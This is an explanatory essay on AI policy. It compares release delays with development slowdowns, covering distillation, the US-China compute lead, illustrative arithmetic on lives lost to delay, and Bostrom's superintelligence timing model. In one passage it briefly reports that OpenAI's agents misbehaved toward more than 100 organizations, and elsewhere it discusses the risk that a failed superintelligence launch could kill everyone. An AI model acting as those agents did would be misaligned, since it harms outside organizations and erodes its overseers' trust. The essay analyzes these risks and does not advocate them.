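Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require many answers. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of this kind of copying. From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

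A distilled copy also performs worse than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A model usually also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

A release delay postpones distillation of the newest model. Rivals could not query Mythos Preview in April, so any company that wanted to distill a model of its class had to wait for Fable 5 in June. Training on the answers then takes more time, during which the leader keeps improving its models. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might last. The delay may therefore lengthen the leader's lead in capabilities while shortening its lead in the market. The benefit is limited because rivals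 can still copy the previous model.

### A lead in research and a lead in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its main advantage over China is in computing power. Parrack puts that advantage at nine to one, and the American lead in research at only a few months. Wang estimates the computing advantage at about seven to one, and Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts it at ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, or about six to one.

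A leading American lab has a smaller advantage in computing power over its Chinese counterpart, about 3.5 to one. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. Speed rises less than computing power because some experiments depend on the results of others, so a lab cannot run them all at once. The estimate is close to the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule a lab with twice its rival's computing power would do research about 1.4 times as fast.

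These numbers allow for a large slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. If the American lab did this and the Chinese lab kept using 64% of its own smaller supply, the two would have almost equal computing power for capabilities research. The American lab would stop extending its lead, but it would fall behind only to the extent that the Chinese lab could save effort by copying.

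The United States would keep its lead in chips through a pause of some weeks, because companies that pause training keep the chips they have and can go on buying more. If China's computing power grew by 180% a year and the United States bought no more chips, China would need a little over two years to close a ninefold gap. A six-week pause would be about a twentieth of that time.

A lead in research can shrink during the same six weeks, because Chinese researchers keep working. The AI Futures Project estimates this lead at four to eight months. It also thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress depends on distilling American models and using American algorithms. If the lead is six months, taking a year to close it means China would progress at half its usual pace, so a six-week halt would shorten the lead by about three weeks.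 The lead would probably shrink faster at first, while Chinese companies were still learning from models already on sale.

The argument from chips applies better to a development slowdown than to a release delay. Parrack assumes that American companies keep deploying AI while they slow research, so that the country can run at least nine times as many AI workers as China. If China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research, the United States has nine and could match that research with half a unit. It would then have 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times China's remaining half unit. A release delay instead lets research continue while keeping the newest model from the wider economy, although the chips can still run the previous one.

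One of the three objections Parrack takes up is that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If the leading Chinese lab now has half of China's chips, pooling would double its supply and cut the American lab's advantage in computing power from 3.5 times to 1.75 times. The American lab's research would still be about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese lab's, but the American lab would have little room left to slow down.

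Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is holding back. This would matter little over a few weeks, since building data centers takes longer, but much more over several years. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run.

The last is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. American companies could speed up again if China came too close, but only if they noticed in time. The table's estimates of the lead range from three to ten months, and none of them includes models that Chinese labs have kept private. This seems the most serious of the three for a pause of half a year or more. A pause of a few weeks would leave the United States ahead even if the shortest estimate is right.

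Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow a company down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A lab that works 10% more slowly loses about 36 days in a year, so it would save time overall if its caution prevented two months of stoppages. The argument is plausible for mild pacing. But a strict compute cap, with a modeled delay of about a year, would still slow a company down unless recklessness would have delayed it by about as long.

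Better security is a stronger reason to think a slower country could keep its lead. If China can steal a model's weights or a lab's methods, it can quickly eliminate much of the American lead. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both want companies to use the time gained by slowing down to protect themselves against spies, who would otherwise steal what the companies developed by racing.

### Rivals who will not wait

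Many politicians and investors believe that any American delay helps China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wants the United States to "outrace them in innovation" and opposes European-style rules, according to Lawfare. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. After the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", Axios reported. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's intervention "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products.

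Axios added that American labs could face a speed limit when Chinese rivals do not. But Qi points out that China has reviewed generative AI services before their launch since August 2023. Companies must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, so American companies would not be the only ones subject to a release rule. Because the Chinese review applies at release, it does not show that Chinese companies would copy an American slowdown in development.

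The length of the hold matters most for the market. If American models are 93 days ahead and companies hold each one for 30 days, the best American product is still about two months ahead of the best Chinese one. If they held each model for more than 93 days, the best model on sale might be Chinese, even though American labs had better unreleased ones. Some customers who switched might not come back, because a business that has built its systems around downloaded weights can keep running them without a supplier. Holding back American models would also delay Chinese labs that distill them, which would offset part of this effect.

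Amodei accepts part of the opposing case, since he does not want the United States to stop while China continues. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees, but asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long. A small advantage in frontier models does not obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. The same questions apply to losing part of a lead, and nobody has shown what a country loses when its lead in models shrinks by three weeks.

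Supporters of a multi-year slowdown usually want China to join. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual agreement. The United States can slow down without losing its lead because it has a nine-to-one advantage in chips, and its negotiators would then have to decide how much of that advantage to give up to get China to slow down too.

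## What the distinction does to estimates of lives lost to delay

The number of lives lost to a delay depends on how many deaths people prevent by using AI, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Invented figures can still show how a release delay and a development slowdown affect the estimate differently. Let *b* be the number of deaths people prevent each day by using the best public model.

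### The cost of each kind of delay

Suppose a new model would raise *b* by *g*. A company holds it back for *d* days, and its successor comes out on time. People lose only the improvement over the previous model:

cost of holding one model = *d* × *g*

If the whole frontier falls *D* days behind instead, every later model reaches the public *D* days late. On a graph of *b* over time, the curve moves *D* days to the right, and each increase in *b* comes *D* days later than it would have. If the increases add up to *G* by some chosen horizon, then

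cost of a setback ≈ *D* × *G*

All the inputs in this example are invented. If a new model raises *b* from 100 to 110 lives a day, holding it back for 30 days loses 30 × 10 = 300 lives. If *b* would rise from 100 to 10,000 over ten years, setting the frontier back by a year loses 365 × 9,900, or about 3.6 million lives. That calculation is exact if *b* levels off at 10,000. If *b* grows by a constant percentage and counting stops at the end of the tenth year, the total is about 2.9 million, because part of the loss comes after that date.

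The setback is 12 times as long as the hold but causes 12,000 times as many deaths, because it postpones a decade of improvements, while the hold postpones a single improvement.

Holding back every model for 30 days loses many more lives than holding back one. The public goes without each model's improvement for 30 days, and over the decade the improvements add up to 9,900 lives saved per day, so the rule loses 30 × 9,900 = 297,000 lives. A one-time 30-day setback to the frontier would lose the same number. The losses from small delays therefore add up, but the delay itself doesn't grow, so treating 30 holds in a decade as a 900-day delay, with 8.9 million lives lost, would be a mistake.

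A release rule is also easier to undo than a slowdown in development. Suppose lawmakers repeal the rule after a year in which it held back three models, each of which would have saved another 10 lives a day. The public gets the newest model at once, and the total loss is 900 lives. If development itself was slowed, companies have to make up the lost research before the public can catch up.

### Pass-through in the estimate

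The figure of 300 assumes that the successor arrives on time. If it doesn't, the pass-through *p* (days of setback per day of hold) joins the two formulas:

cost = *d* × (*g* + *pG*)

If the 30-day hold sets the frontier back by one day, that day adds 9,900 lives to the 300.

| Delay | Calculation | Lives lost (invented inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| One model held for 30 days | 30 × 10 | 300 |
| The same hold, with the frontier set back one day | 300 + 1 × 9,900 | 10,200 |
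| The same hold, with the frontier set back nine days | 300 + 9 × 9,900 | 89,400 |
| Every model held for 30 days over ten years | 30 × 9,900 | 297,000 |
| The frontier set back one year | 365 × 9,900 | 3.6 million |

The two parts of the loss are equal when *p* = *g*/*G* = 10/9,900, or about 0.1%. For a 30-day hold, that is a setback of 44 minutes. A pass-through between zero and 30% seemed reasonable for a rule that delays only public access, which means this one hold would lose between 300 and 89,400 lives. Nobody appears to have measured the pass-through. It could even be negative, because a hold can free some chips for research. If that moved the frontier forward by an hour, the hold would save about 410 lives and lose 300.

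The choice of horizon matters almost as much. If the count stops when *b* reaches 1,000, a one-day setback means 900 lives lost instead of 9,900, and the two parts are equal at a pass-through of 1.1%. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade therefore has far more reason to worry about pass-through than someone who expects a series of modestly better tools, even if they agree on what the next model can do.

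Some users would not have been ready for the new model anyway, and this lowers the first part of the cost. Suppose that 6 of the 10 extra lives a day depend on hospitals that need another two months to prepare, whichever model they end up using. A 30-day hold makes no difference to their patients, so it costs 30 × 4 = 120 lives. If *a* is the share of the improvement that users could not have used during the hold, the full formula is

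cost = *d* × ((1 − *a*)*g* + *pG*)

But *G* cannot be inferred from *a*. Hospitals that are unprepared this year may be waiting eagerly for a model three years from now. With the first part down to 120 lives, a pass-through of only 0.04% would add as many again. The more delay users absorb, therefore, the more the total depends on whether the hold slows research.

### What a delay might save

A hold can also prevent deaths if the company uses the time to find and fix dangers. Suppose testers discover that the model would have helped criminals shut down hospitals, and the fix prevents 500 deaths. The hold then saves a net 200 lives if it doesn't slow research, but results in a net loss of 9,700 lives if it sets the frontier back by a day.

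A small change in the chance of a catastrophe could outweigh all of these losses. The world has about 8 billion people, so reducing the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. The hold that loses 300 lives would save as many as it loses if it reduced that chance by one in 27 million. A day's setback to the frontier would have to reduce it by one in 780,000, and a year's setback by one in 2,200. If a year's slowdown gave researchers time to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, 22 times as many as it lost in the example.

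The same arithmetic applies to a delay that raises the risk of extinction, as Lifland fears a release-only delay does. If a 30-day hold raised that risk by one in 27 million, the expected number of deaths would be twice what the simple formula implies. Nobody can estimate the effect of a short hold that precisely. So for anyone who takes extinction seriously, whether a delay raises or lowers the risk matters more than how many people die waiting for the model.

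### Bostrom's model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs deaths during a delay against the chance of catastrophe for a much larger event, the launch of superintelligence. He begins with a choice between launching it immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

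(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below a third.

He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the chance of failure declines. His formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the chance of failure has fallen to

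(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Beyond that point, people are more likely to die while waiting than to benefit from a safer launch. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that point comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in eight months.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
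| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and often when it is very slow, because waiting removes little. Bostrom also changes his other assumptions one after another. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life makes the wait 1.1 years, after which the launch still has an 18% chance of killing everyone.

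The death rate in this model is too high for short waits. A constant rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The rates differ because real deaths are concentrated in old age, while the model spreads the risk evenly over everyone's remaining years. With 0.8% in the formula, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes nearly 11 years. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but even at 1% the wait would be more than eight years. The paper's preference for short delays therefore depends a good deal on this simplification, at least in this version of the model.

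### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The paper's fuller model separates the time needed to build a system with the required abilities from a pause before people deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, since researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first three or four months of the pause and by 25% a year for the next twelve. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year, and finally to 2%.

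Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and about 16 months if it is 50%. If society can also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan in both cases is to have it immediately and pause for 16 months before launching it. That is 3.7 years earlier than launching in five years without a pause. If the risk is 80% today, the best launch date is 2.2 years later than the five-year date.

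Under many of its assumptions, the paper's results support its motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the advice to hurry depends on a burst of safety progress once the system is finished, which Bostrom assumes and cannot yet observe. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system than from its predecessors, there would be much less reason to hurry to build it.

His pause would also restrict more than public access, unlike the release delay that Anthropic imposed on Mythos. He would ideally place it before "maximum scaleup or general deployment". His model assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. A company that kept an AI system from its customers while using it to build a stronger one would break that assumption, because it would be scaling up during the pause and taking the risk that the pause is meant to reduce.

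Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. The system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time its risk falls by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such a test can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises that risk. People are better off on average with tests in all eight scenarios, because they can launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad. A fixed 30-day or 60-day hold loses this advantage unless officials can end it early or extend it.

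Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the position of Bostrom's paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026): slowing down might make sense "at the very end of the exponential", but it is risky. The paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its own lead to take precautions, since such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He adds that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

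### Replies to Bostrom

Much of the criticism concerns whose interests the model counts. The model covers only people alive now, and values only the length and quality of their lives. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had earlier weighed the danger to humanity as a whole from launching against the danger from waiting, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder warned that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. Bostrom's results, which include launching at a risk of 18%, are roughly what one would expect from this warning.

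In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Nobody asks the dying whether they consent to a delay either, but people can reverse a decision to wait, at least for those still alive, and they could not reverse an extinction. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as just a calculation, and fears that policymakers will take such conclusions literally.

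Readers made similar points in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit wrote that people want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting and concern for aging parents favors hurrying. That is fair for families, but no similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Another critic, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not think this view is right all things considered, only that it may deserve some weight, and that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones.

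One reader reran the model to measure how much the restriction to living people matters. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, then in the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and expect 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120. Every wait in the table above would be at least four years longer. If they would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case. This is the most useful of the replies because it shows that a person can care mainly about people now alive and still reject the paper's short delays.

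A supporter of the paper objected to giving possible future people so much weight that billions of living people barely count. He also conceded that his case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low.

Other readers questioned the assumption that people must either get superintelligence or die on the usual schedule. Medicine might extend lives considerably with the help of weaker AI systems, or without AI. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls sharply before the launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, although people would lose much less by waiting if it happened. The objection is stronger for a slowdown that leaves today's models on sale, because doctors and researchers could keep using them. Bostrom also assumes that everyone would get the 1,400 years of life. If only the rich could afford the treatments,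 or if those who controlled the technology used it to oppress everyone else, the average person would have much less to gain from an early launch.

### Using a figure for the wrong kind of delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day applies to delays in superintelligence, so multiplying it by the length of a release hold can mislead. A 30-day hold would account for 5.1 million deaths only if the pass-through were 1, so that superintelligence also arrived 30 days later. If the hold set the frontier back by one day, the figure would be 170,000. Both figures assume that superintelligence would succeed and would end all death on its first day.

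In the invented example, applying the rate for a setback to a single 30-day hold gives 297,000 deaths instead of 300, which is nearly a thousand times too many. The larger number is right for a rule that holds back every model for the whole decade, so an opponent of release rules should use it only against a permanent rule.

The opposite mistake greatly understates the lives lost to a slowdown. Multiplying the next model's improvement of 10 lives a day by 365 gives a loss of 3,650 lives for a year's setback, instead of 3.6 million. Customers can fall back on an older model during either a hold or a slowdown, but when the frontier is a year behind, the model they lack may be several generations better. Hua found that programmers lost little during the 19 days without Fable 5, but that was a hold, so the finding cannot show that a year-long slowdown would do little harm.

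The formula for a setback can also overstate the number of lives lost to a slowdown, because it leaves out anything the public gains in the meantime. Suppose Larsen and Dean's compute cap gave customers enough extra computing power to raise *b* from 100 to 130 for a year. That would save about 11,000 lives, which is far fewer than 3.6 million. But if better models would have raised *b* by only 20 in total, a year's setback would mean 7,300 lives lost, and the cap would save more people than that even without counting its effect on safety.

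The benefits of one kind of delay can also be wrongly credited to the other. Someone who defends a release hold by citing the rapid safety progress in Bostrom's pause is claiming a benefit of stopping the scale-up, but a release hold does not stop it. Similarly, a company that postpones its next pretraining run does not thereby protect its finished model from hackers.
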